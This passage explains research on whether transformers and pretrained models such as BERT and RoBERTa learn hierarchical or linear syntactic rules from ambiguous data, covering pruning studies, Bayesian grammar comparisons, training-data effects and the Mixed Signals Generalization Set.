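The scores also count only the first word. In a later check, DuSell and Cotterell trained plain transformers by next-word prediction and calculated the probability they gave each whole question. On the withheld questions, the networks gave the correct first word a probability of 64.5% on average. They gave the complete correct question only 0.5%, compared with 11.2% for the complete question under the linear rule. A network can therefore favor the correct first auxiliary and still be more likely to produce the linear-rule question than the correct one.

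On McCoy and colleagues' original tense task, DuSell and Cotterell's plain transformers produced the correct main verb only 8.6% of the time and followed the linear rule 91.2% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues obtained 75% correct with the same objective. DuSell and Cotterell used much smaller networks, with about 200,000 weights, and did not continue training long after the networks had learned the task. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered, but it shows that next-word prediction alone is not enough to produce the hierarchical rule.

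### Two rules in one network

A network starts giving hierarchical answers only after a delay, which raises the question of what then happens to the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules inside their next-word transformers by pruning, that is, switching off parts of a trained network and observing what the rest can do.

These transformers have six layers with eight attention heads each, for a total of 48. Attention heads are units that combine information from different words in parallel. The researchers attached a gate to each head, froze the original weights, and trained the gates with a penalty for leaving them open. At the end, every gate was either open or closed, and the heads with open gates formed a subnetwork.

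They chose the gates in three ways:

- To find a compressed version of the network, they minimized the loss on the ambiguous training data.
- To find a hierarchical subnetwork, they minimized the loss on 100 disambiguating examples with the correct answers.
- To find a linear subnetwork, they minimized the loss on the training data while maximizing it on the disambiguating examples.

They applied all three to a network saved after 15,000 steps, when its generalization accuracy was 30%. The compressed version lost about 80% of the heads, kept its accuracy on ordinary sentences and scored 23% on the withheld questions. The search for a hierarchical subnetwork found one that scored 100% on the withheld questions. The search for a linear subnetwork found one that scored 0% on them and 100% on ordinary sentences, as the linear rule predicts.

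Ahuja and colleagues repeated the searches after every 1,000 steps of training. They found a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. They could still find both for most of the rest of training, even as the whole network moved toward the hierarchical rule. So the late rise in accuracy did not require the network to build the hierarchical rule then or erase the linear one. Pruning gave similar results for tense reinflection and simple agreement.

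To test whether the search itself had created these rules by choosing the right heads, Ahuja and colleagues also pruned networks with random weights. They found neither subnetwork, so most of what the subnetworks need must have come from training. But the search for the hierarchical subnetwork used 100 examples with the hierarchical answer. It therefore shows that some combination of the trained heads can follow that rule, not that the complete network runs two separate rules that compete to determine its output.

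A further experiment supports the idea that ambiguous training data lead a network to keep both rules. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, a much larger share than the 1% or less that Warstadt and colleagues used for inoculation. The whole network now generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and the researchers found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule. They tried 128 combinations of pruning settings, and the lowest score on the withheld questions was 25%, the score expected from guessing among four auxiliaries.

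They also tried the reverse, adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule. The network settled at 0% on the withheld questions, and pruning found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule while still handling ordinary sentences. Pruning therefore recovered a subnetwork for a rule only when that rule fit all the training data.

Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8, but networks with one head per layer did not. On average over five seeds, pruning found neither a hierarchical nor a linear subnetwork in the one-head networks, even though the whole networks scored about 70% on the withheld questions, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer. A network can therefore score fairly high without coexisting subnetworks.

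Ahuja and colleagues leave the behavior of the one-head networks unexplained, perhaps partly because pruning whole heads is a coarse method when there are so few. Six gates allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while 48 gates allow about 280 trillion. If a single head contributes to both rules, no choice of gates can separate the two rules.

### Why predicting whole sentences might favor phrase structure

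A network trained on next-word prediction has to account for whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues therefore suggest that if a learner prefers simplicity, the relevant comparison is between descriptions of all the sentences in a language, not between the two rules alone. A description that uses phrases may be shorter overall, even though "move the first auxiliary" looks simpler than "move the auxiliary of the main clause".

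The argument comes from Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), who applied it to children in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*. They asked which kind of grammar an ideal learner would choose after hearing the speech that adults addressed to one child, Adam. The learner could represent grammars with and without phrase structure and started with no preference between the two kinds. To compare grammars, Perfors and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

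p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the data. The prior, p(G), is higher for simpler grammars. The likelihood, p(D | G), is higher when the grammar predicts the observed sentences and wastes little probability on others. Their product is proportional to the posterior, p(G | D), the probability of the grammar given the data. With logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log-posterior = log-likelihood + log-prior + a constant

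The constant is the same for every grammar, so it doesn't affect the comparison. All these numbers are negative, and the best grammar is the one whose number is closest to zero.

Perfors and colleagues replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, and removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex ones. They compared four kinds of grammar:

- A flat grammar is a list of the observed sentence types, each a sequence of categories. It fits the data best but grows with every new type.
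- A one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. It is very simple but fits badly.
- A regular grammar builds a sentence from one end to the other, adding one category at a time.
- A context-free grammar builds phrases and can use the same kind of phrase in different places.

The table shows log-posteriors for their hand-designed grammars, with the best regular and the best context-free grammar at each size.

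| Sentence types in the data | Flat | One-state | Regular | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **−116** | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 67 | −1,480 | **−764** | −875 | −856 |
| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | **−2,730** |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | **−27,678** |

With only eight very short sentence types, memorizing them is best. As the sentences become more varied, the memorized list gets too long and the one-state grammar fits too badly. A regular grammar has to repeat many of its rules when the same kind of phrase appears in a new position, while a context-free grammar can reuse them. On the full data, the context-free grammar leads the best regular grammar by 101 in log probability, which makes it about 10⁴³ times as probable.

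The winning grammar also generated correct questions with a relative clause inside the subject, although the data contained no direct evidence for them. Perfors and colleagues conclude that a learner could infer phrase structure from the language as a whole, without an innate belief that language has it. This is a reply to step 4 of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The reply assumes that the learner can represent phrase structure and search well enough to find a good grammar, and it does not show that children learn this way.

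### Two datasets and four grammars

To apply this idea to transformers, Ahuja and colleagues used simple agreement, because a grammar for single sentences is easier to write than one for pairs of statements and questions. They built a context-free grammar in which each verb agrees with its subject and a regular grammar in which each verb agrees with the most recent noun. Each grammar generates 180 sentence types, and 120 of these are common to both. The training data came from the 120 shared types, and the 60 types unique to each grammar were used to test for its rule.

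They also made a small version without relative clauses. Its two grammars generated 18 types each, 12 of them shared. In both versions, they filled in words to make 50,000 training sentences.

Their prior penalizes every choice needed to write down a grammar. With their standard setting, for instance, each additional symbol for a kind of phrase halves the prior probability, before counting the rules that use it. For the larger dataset, the context-free grammar had 25 such symbols and 38 rules, while the regular grammar had 41 symbols and 63 rules. For the smaller dataset, the two grammars were almost the same size, with 21 and 22 rules.

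| Grammar | 120 types: log-likelihood | 120 types: log-prior | 120 types: log-posterior | 12 types: log-likelihood | 12 types: log-prior | 12 types: log-posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −639 | −367 | **−1006** | −34 | −169 | −203 |
| Regular | −616 | −619 | −1235 | −30 | −190 | −220 |
| Flat | −574 | −4567 | −5141 | −30 | −281 | −311 |
| One-state | −2297 | −58 | −2355 | −121 | −51 | **−172** |

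On 120 types, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free grammar, by 23, but its prior is worse by 252, so the context-free grammar scores better overall by 229. On 12 types, phrase structure saves too little to make up for its added complexity, and the one-state grammar scores best.

The transformers matched this pattern. Those trained on 120 types chose the correct main verb in nearly 100% of the test sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule. Those trained on 12 types scored close to 50% and predicted the hierarchical and linear test sentences about equally well, so they showed no preference for either rule.

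Ahuja and colleagues checked whether the result depended on their choice of prior by varying its two main settings in 49 combinations. In every combination, the context-free grammar beat the regular one on the larger dataset, and the one-state grammar beat the context-free one on the smaller dataset.

They also checked whether the result depended on poorly written grammars, using an automatic search that merged symbols whenever this improved the posterior. On 120 types, the minimized context-free grammar scored −984 and the minimized regular grammar −1051. The context-free grammar still scored higher, but its lead fell from 229 to 67, so much of the original gap came from avoidable complexity in the hand-built regular grammar. On 12 types, minimization raised the context-free grammar's score to −155, above that of the one-state grammar. But the minimized grammar also generated sentences that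 follow the linear rule, so preferring it would not mean preferring the hierarchical rule.

### How well simplicity explains the preference

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, from two datasets, is correlational and that establishing a cause would require studying the networks' internal workings. Besides being better described by a different grammar, the larger dataset has ten times as many sentence types and includes relative clauses, so the same result would be expected if varied sentences help a network learn phrase structure. A stronger test would include many datasets, some of them varied but better described by a linear grammar.

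The comparison also pairs the hierarchical agreement rule only with a context-free grammar and the linear rule only with a regular one. The difference between the two grammars' priors may therefore be due more to how much must be written out in any grammar without reusable phrases than to the linear agreement rule itself.

The calculation also counts each sentence type once, but the transformers saw 50,000 sentences, or roughly 400 for each of the 120 types. Repeating the data multiplies the log-likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged. The hand-built regular grammar gains 23 on the context-free grammar with each repetition, so it would move ahead after eleven. With 400 repetitions, the flat grammar would beat all the others, and an ideal learner would memorize the list of sentence types.

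Perfors and colleagues had the same problem with Adam's data. When they counted every occurrence of a sentence instead of counting each sentence type once, a grammar without phrase structure scored best. They argued for a model in which speakers sometimes build a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeat one from memory, and in that model the context-free grammar scored best again. This is reasonable for people, who often reuse phrases such as *How's it going?* It is less clear why it should describe a transformer, whose training loss counts a sentence each time it appears.

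Training time and depth also affected what the transformers learned, but the ideal learner has no counterpart to either. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain why transformers take so long to adopt the hierarchical rule, or why Murty and colleagues' deepest networks failed to adopt it. Ahuja and colleagues' own result on 12 types also depended on depth. Transformers with more than four layers showed no preference between the rules, but those with two layers chose the correct main verb almost 0% of the time, so they were following the linear rule.

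## Which training sentences decide the rule, and why runs disagree

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly changed the network, the objective or the length of training. Qin and colleagues kept these fixed and changed the training sentences. They trained transformers like Ahuja and colleagues' on next-word prediction for 300,000 steps, with the same 50 seeds for each training set. One kind of sentence largely determined whether the networks learned the hierarchical rule, and mixtures of sentence types made runs with different seeds disagree.

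### Center-embedded and right-branching sentences

In *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*, the relative clause comes at the end and does not interrupt the main clause. Linguists call such sentences right-branching. The subject *unicorn* comes directly before *does*, so a model that tracks only pairs of neighboring words can predict the auxiliary by learning that *does* follows singular nouns and *do* follows plural ones.

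Tracking neighboring words fails on a center-embedded sentence such as *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high-five your peacocks*. The word before the second auxiliary is *confuse*, which doesn't show whether the subject is singular or plural. Looking back a fixed number of words doesn't help, because embedded clauses vary in length and often contain a noun of their own. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree represents the link between a verb and its distant subject more efficiently than a record of word sequences does.

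In the question task, only the copied statements can include center embedding. To find out whether they matter, the researchers kept all the question examples and changed only the copies:

| Statements to copy | Result on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| None | all 50 runs missed the hierarchical rule |
| Right-branching only | all 50 runs missed the hierarchical rule |
| Center-embedded only | most runs favored the hierarchical rule |

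Every network scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. Ahuja and colleagues had already found that removing all the copies hurt generalization, and this experiment identifies which ones help. A copied statement does not show how to form a question, so the evidence for the hierarchical rule was indirect. Qin and colleagues connect this to the linguist David Lightfoot's 1989 position that children can learn a rule from simple examples of it if they hear rich enough sentences elsewhere.

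Some networks learned neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one. In a further experiment, the researchers trained networks on 50,000 questions and 50,000 copied statements, and varied how many of the copies were right-branching and how many were center-embedded. When 99% of the copies were right-branching, the networks scored 0% on the withheld questions, as expected under the linear rule. When all of them were right-branching, the score rose to about 25%, the level of guessing. The 500 center-embedded copies had therefore been enough to make the networks follow the linear rule. When only 1% of the copies were right-branching, the median score was much lower than when none were.

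The tense task needs no copying, because its training examples can include center embedding and still be ambiguous. *The keys to the cabinets are here* and *The keys that unlock the cabinets are here* fit either rule because both nouns are plural. Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded examples from 5% to 95% and tested the two sentence types separately. With 5%, most runs scored below chance on sentences with a prepositional phrase and around chance on those with a relative clause. By 50%, most runs succeeded on both, so training on more relative clauses also improved agreement across prepositional phrases.

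The explanation based on neighboring words is less convincing for this task. In the ambiguous examples, the nearest noun always has the same number as the subject, so the linear rule works just as well across a relative clause as across a prepositional phrase. Relative clauses like *keys that unlock the cabinet*, in which *keys* is the subject of both the clause's verb and the main verb, promoted the hierarchical rule more than clauses like *keys that the bear uses*. In question formation, the two types promoted it equally well.

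### Agreement and meaning

Center embedding may help only because the auxiliary has to agree with a distant subject. *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers* (Yedetore and Kim, 2024) tested this by removing plurals from the artificial English, so that every subject took *does* or *doesn't*. The training set still contained center-embedded statements to copy, but without agreement these were usually not enough. Eight of ten next-word networks followed the linear rule on all the withheld questions from step 50,000 onward, and the other two ended at 43% and 67%.

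Agreement could help by making the network distinguish the main auxiliary from the first one. Consistent with this, networks quickly learned the hierarchical rule when Yedetore and Kim also trained them to mark the main auxiliary, as in *the newt ( does ) sleep*. Training them to mark the main verb instead did not help.

Their main experiment added information about meaning. Besides copying statements and forming questions, the networks translated each statement into logical notation. For *the newts who do fly don't see the yak*, the translation is

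¬See(ιx.Newt(x) ∧ Fly(x), ιy.Yak(y))

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ιx means roughly "the x such that". The notation ignores the difference between singular and plural. To translate the sentence correctly, the network has to treat *don't* as negating the seeing, not the flying.

Over ten runs of small encoder-decoder transformers with early stopping, the added translations raised the average share of hierarchical answers from 5% to 60%. Larger encoder-decoder networks trained for 300,000 steps mostly stayed above 75% after the first 10,000. With translations, networks trained to predict the next word also reached the hierarchical rule much sooner, and their scores varied much less between seeds.

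Translation may help because the formula resembles the question, with ¬ moving to the front just as *don't* does. To test this, Yedetore and Kim replaced negation with tense and put the tense symbol at the end of the formula. Translation still helped, and it also helped when they removed agreement. But copying logical formulas without translating sentences into them did not help, so the networks needed the link between sentences and meanings.

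This is a possible answer to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since children hear sentences in situations that give clues to their meaning. But those clues are much less exact than a logical formula, and Yedetore and Kim describe their notation as an upper bound on what a child could work out about a sentence's meaning.

### Runs that do not settle

Even when most training sentences favored one rule, some runs never settled on it. Qin and colleagues measured this instability with total variation, the average change in generalization accuracy from one saved version of the network to the next. If the accuracies are a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, then

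total variation = (|a₁ − a₀| + |a₂ − a₁| + … + |aₙ − aₙ₋₁|) / n

Two invented runs that both end at 100% show how it works:

| Run | Accuracy at five points (%) | Size of each change | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 30, 80, 100, 100 | 30, 50, 20, 0 | 100 / 4 = 25 |
| Swinging | 0, 90, 20, 80, 100 | 90, 70, 60, 20 | 240 / 4 = 60 |

The researchers saved each network every 2,000 steps, or about 150 times per run. A single smooth rise from 0% to 100% therefore gives a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points, whether it happens early or late. This means the measure counts switching back and forth as instability, but not learning a rule late.

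On McCoy and colleagues' original question data, every run scored 0% on the withheld questions when the training loss flattened out. Accuracy on these questions then began to rise, but it swung widely in many runs. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on ordinary sentences distinguished these runs from the stable ones.

Qin and colleagues compared five mixtures of right-branching and center-embedded copies. In all five, the stable runs ended at 0% or 100%, and less stable runs tended to end further from both. When nearly all the copies were of one type, most runs settled on the rule that type favors. With a more even mixture, more runs stayed unstable. Even when only 10% of the copies were right-branching, the runs that settled were split between the two rules.

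On this account, the late improvement that Murty and colleagues observed comes from competition between two parts of the training set. Qin and colleagues report that without this competition, a network learns one of the rules directly. The account fits Ahuja and colleagues' discovery of subnetworks for both rules inside one network, and it offers an explanation for why the improvement comes late, which their simplicity argument did not. It does not explain why, with the same training sentences, one seed leads to the hierarchical rule and another to the linear one.

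### How variety discourages memorization

A run can be stable because the network has memorized particular sentence structures rather than learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues tested this by varying the number of distinct syntax trees among 50,000 center-embedded copies. Sentences with different words can share a tree, as *My unicorn loves her rabbit* and *Your zebra eats some apples* do. They counted a run as committed to a rule if its generalization accuracy ended above 95% or below 5%.

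| Distinct trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable training |
| 50 or more | stable training with the hierarchical rule |

To check that the networks in the top row had memorized structures, the researchers trained some on copies that all had the same tree. These networks formed correct questions from statements with that tree or a similar one. Their accuracy fell toward the 25% expected from guessing as the statements' trees differed more from the training tree.

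When 99% of the copies were right-branching, increasing the number of trees among the remaining 1% led to the same three stages, but the networks ended with the linear rule instead of the intended one. In these experiments, variety made networks more likely to adopt a general rule, and the proportion of center-embedded sentences largely determined which one.

A more varied vocabulary can also weaken a shortcut. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary words. If the example is *cat dog dog* (ABB), the correct continuation of *hen fox* is *fox*. If the example is *cat dog cat* (ABA), the correct continuation is *hen*. The intended rule is to check whether the example's third word matches its first or second, then apply the same pattern to the new pair.

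In one condition, each word appeared in only one role throughout training. For example, *cat* and *hen* might fill only role A, and *dog* and *fox* only role B. A network could then ignore the first two words. If the third word was an A-word, it could repeat the first word of the new pair, and if it was a B-word, the second. This shortcut fits every training example. At test time, the researchers swapped the roles. After *dog cat cat*, the correct continuation of *fox hen* is *hen*, but the shortcut gives *fox* because *cat* was an A-word in training.

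With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks failed this test even though they did well on ordinary examples. With larger vocabularies, they passed it, although the identity of the words had predicted the answer in every training example. This is likely because the shortcut requires the network to store the role of every word, which takes far more memory with 10,000 words, while the intended rule only requires it to compare words.

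Even without the one-role restriction, correct answers did not show that a network was using the intended rule. Li and Webb looked for an internal representation of the pattern by replacing the typical activity for ABA with that for ABB, or the reverse, at the third word. They counted how often the answer changed to match. When networks first reached 95% accuracy, the answer changed in 5% of cases with 100 words but in nearly all cases with 500 or more. Using ten patterns instead of two raised the figure for 100 words to 95%. Training long enough on two patterns also raised it sharply.

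Networks without attention depended on vocabulary size in much the same way, so Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data mattered more than the transformer design. But their task does not involve phrase structure, so the result does not settle whether a learner needs built-in structure for grammar.

### What an average can hide

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives a case in which an average would mislead. When 90% of the copied statements were center-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the withheld questions, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, while some scored 0%. An average near 70% could come from either pattern, and a single six-layer run would not reveal the split, so experimenters need to report the scores of many runs.

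Longer training and more favorable data did not remove the split. The networks trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in Qin and colleagues' experiments, and some still learned the linear rule even when all the copies were center-embedded. The split also remained when the researchers measured the loss on the withheld questions, so it was not a side effect of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

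A network's internals can give some indication of which rule it will follow. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 79 transformers trained to form questions, which differed essentially only in their seeds. All were perfect on ordinary sentences, but on the withheld questions they split into one group that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. The researchers used only ambiguous sentences to look for early attention heads that focused on the main auxiliary when the network was about to form a question.

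They found such heads in 59 networks. Their reported accuracy figures imply that about 45 of these favored the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 networks without such a head. The presence of a head is therefore a useful clue to the rule, but far from decisive. In an ambiguous sentence the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that picks out the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Disabling the heads hardly changed the networks' answers, so the heads were a sign of the rule but weren't needed to apply it.

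Li and colleagues also found a group of runs that followed a rule they had not planned to test. They trained 270 transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using examples that fit two rules. Under one rule, a string was valid if it had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also required the parentheses to be properly nested. On strings that separated these rules, some one-layer networks judged only by whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. That rule would have misclassified half of the invalid training strings, yet the same networks classified those strings almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar kinds of strings. On a disambiguating test, a network can therefore follow a rule that doesn't fit its training data.

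A model's pretraining seed can still matter after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned the transformers to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from outside them, while the generalization test mixed the two groups.

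The networks' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but each network's best generalization accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing networks by low pretraining loss would not have helped much in finding the best generalizers, since only 2 of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalized best.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with fourteen seeds each. Except in borderline cases, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Fine-tuning a single pretrained model many times can therefore give consistent results that would not hold for another copy pretrained on the same data with a different seed.

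## The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

Pretraining on text might lead a model to prefer grammatical rules, even if its design doesn't. Two studies from 2020 tested this by fine-tuning pretrained models on ambiguous data. The first found that one model usually followed the hierarchical rule on three tasks out of four. The second introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, a benchmark of twenty tasks, and used it to compare models pretrained on different amounts of text. Models with little pretraining could detect most of the grammatical features in the benchmark, but they rarely used them when a simpler feature also fit the training data.

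### One pretrained model on four tasks

In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that had learned to fill in missing words in over 3 billion words of text. BERT only had to sort sentences into two classes, whereas McCoy and colleagues' networks had to produce questions. In one task, BERT learned to accept *Has the man who is going seen the cat?* and reject *Is the man who going has seen the cat?* These examples fit both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary and a rule that moves the last auxiliary. The test included *Is the man has seen the cat who going?*, which is ungrammatical but follows the last-auxiliary rule.

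The other three tasks were:

- **Reflexives.** BERT judged whether words like *himself* and *themselves* had a suitable noun to refer to. In *The boy that loves ladies talks to themselves*, there is a plural noun earlier in the sentence, which satisfies the linear rule, but it is inside the relative clause, where *themselves* cannot refer to it.
- **Negative polarity.** Words like *any* usually need a negation. *Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs* has an earlier negation, but again it is inside the relative clause, so the sentence is ungrammatical.
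- **Tense.** BERT judged whether the verb in the embedded clause was in the past tense. In training, this verb always came first. In test sentences such as *The critic praised a lady who sings arias*, it came second.

Each task had 10,000 training sentences and 20 fine-tuning runs. Warstadt and Bowman scored test sentences in pairs and counted a pair as correct only if BERT classified both sentences correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Every run scored over 99% on questions. The median was over 99% on tense and over 92% on reflexives, although some reflexive runs got only about half the pairs right. The median on negative polarity was close to 0%, and the best run scored 32%.

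The negative polarity result does not show that BERT learned the linear rule. Only six of the 20 runs classified the test sentences consistently, and those six grouped together the sentences with *any* near the end. *Any* was also in the main clause of these sentences, so the grouping fits both a linear and a hierarchical rule that the experimenters had not planned to test. The task may also have been a poor choice, because people tend to accept some of the ungrammatical test sentences at first.

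The tense result is the best evidence of a general preference, because sorting sentences by the tense of an embedded verb is an arbitrary task that BERT is unlikely to have learned during pretraining. BERT may, however, have already learned from its pretraining text that certain questions and reflexives are ungrammatical, in which case fine-tuning only had to attach a label to that knowledge.

Some other surface rule could have produced the right answers by coincidence. Warstadt and Bowman estimate how likely this is by assuming that a surface rule has a one-in-four chance of matching the hierarchical rule on any given task. The chance of matching on at least three of four tasks is then

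4 · (1/4)³ · (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 13/256 ≈ 5%

This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but their sentences have similar structures, so one surface rule could succeed on several of them. Warstadt and Bowman also did not compare BERT with a version that had not been pretrained. They relied on McCoy and colleagues' results to argue that such a version would probably have followed the linear rule. Because they tested only one pretrained model, they could not measure how much text a model needs to acquire the preference.

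### Nine features and twenty tasks

To study how the amount of pretraining text affects which rule a model learns, Warstadt and colleagues built tasks in which a model can classify the training sentences by either a linguistic feature or a surface feature. A linguistic feature depends on grammar, while a surface feature depends only on which words or characters a sentence contains and where they are.

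| Type | Feature | Sentence with it | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Has the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Main verb is in its *-ing* form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
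| Surface | Starts with *the* | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Is longer than a set number of words | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Contains *the* | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Has *the* before *a* | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Capitalizes words as in a title | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

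In the control construction, one noun has a role in relation to two words. In *Sue is eager to sleep*, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In *Sue is likely to sleep*, Sue would sleep, but "likely" describes the whole event, not Sue. The two sentences look alike, so a model needs some knowledge of how words such as *eager* and *likely* behave to tell them apart.

The set pairs each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In a task's training data, sentences with both features are labeled 1 and sentences with neither are labeled 0. The model can fit these labels with the intended rule, which uses the linguistic feature, or with the rival rule, which uses the surface feature. In nine control tasks, one for each feature, only that feature predicts the label.

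The researchers chose features that their models could plausibly detect. For example, they dropped a task about whether a sentence contains antonyms because, even with unambiguous data, only the model with the most pretraining could solve it. They used irregular verbs because a model could recognize a regular past-tense verb by its ending alone.

### Eight sentences from one task

A program generated the sentences in groups of eight. This group comes from the task that pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of *the*:

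| Use | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
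| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | yes | yes |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | no | no |

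Each of the eight sentences contains exactly one verb in the *-ing* form, so the presence of such a verb does not distinguish them. To use the linguistic feature, a model has to identify the main verb.

The two training sentences fit both rules, but the rules give opposite answers on the inoculation and test sentences. The test sentences also have a different structure from the training sentences, because a model can do well on generated data by memorizing the sentence templates that produced it. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses words that did not appear in that role during training.

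The auxiliary sentences fit both rules but have the structure of the test sentences. They help show whether a bad test score comes from the surface rule. Suppose a model had instead learned to check whether the first verb is in its *-ing* form. This rule fits both training sentences, whose first verbs are *hating* and *hated*. On the two test sentences, it gives the same wrong answers as the rule about *the*, but it also gets the auxiliary sentences wrong, which the rule about *the* gets right. Other training templates place the clauses differently, which makes a model less likely to learn the first-verb rule, but the auxiliary sentences can also reveal other unplanned rules.

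### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues measured each model's preference with the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule gives on the test sentences. The formula is

score = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly labels 1 and 0. The linguistic rule determines which labels are correct.

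Suppose a test has 50 sentences of each class and the model follows the linguistic rule on 80% of each. Then TP and TN are 40, FP and FN are 10, and the score is

(40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / √(50 · 50 · 50 · 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. When the two classes are equally large and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is twice the generalization accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 50% gives 0. A score near 0 is therefore as hard to interpret as an accuracy near 50%.

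### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

The thirteen models were versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that, like BERT, learns by filling in missing words. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve of them on Wikipedia articles and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They selected these from a larger group, keeping the ones that predicted missing words best. The thirteenth was RoBERTa-base, a publicly available model that other researchers had pretrained on about 30 billion words.

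For each ambiguous task, the researchers made four training sets of about 10,000 sentences. One was fully ambiguous, and the other three contained 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of inoculation sentences, labeled according to the linguistic rule. They also fine-tuned at three learning rates, which determine how much each training step changes the weights. The number of runs was

13 models × 3 learning rates × (9 control tasks + 20 ambiguous tasks × 4 training sets) = 3,471

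Most models scored close to 1 on most of the control tasks, even with very little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks about adjectives and the control construction. If a model scored below 0.7 on the control task for a feature, the researchers excluded its results at the same learning rate on ambiguous tasks with that feature. A score of 0.7 corresponds to 85% correct when the classes are balanced and accuracy is equal on both.

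After fully ambiguous training, by contrast, the twelve models pretrained on less data mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base favored the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface rule in many runs. So a model that was able to use a linguistic feature to classify new kinds of sentences could still rely on a surface feature instead when both predicted the same labels.

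Inoculation showed differences between models that all followed the surface rule at first:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of inoculation sentences at which the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already partway at 0% |

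At 0.1%, a model that follows the surface rule gets only ten of the 10,000 training sentences wrong. On the task that pairs irregular verbs with capitalization, those ten sentences were enough for RoBERTa-base to adopt the linguistic rule, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following the capitalization rule on this task but never learned the linguistic one, so evidence against a rival rule does not necessarily teach a model the intended one.

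### Length and capitalization

The preference also depended on the surface feature. Even without inoculation, most models followed the linguistic rule when the surface feature was sentence length. When it was capitalization, they strongly favored the surface rule. They also tended to favor the surface rule when the feature was the presence of *the* or the order of *the* and *a*, but less strongly.

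Because of this variation, whether a model appears to have a general linguistic or surface bias depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. The same models would have looked more linguistic if more of the tasks had been about length, and less so if more had been about capitalization.

RoBERTa-base did best relative to the other models on tasks about the presence of *the*. Although *the* predicted every training label, RoBERTa-base usually based its answers on the linguistic feature, which none of the other models did without inoculation. Nearly all the models could detect *the*, but they differed more in whether they used it.

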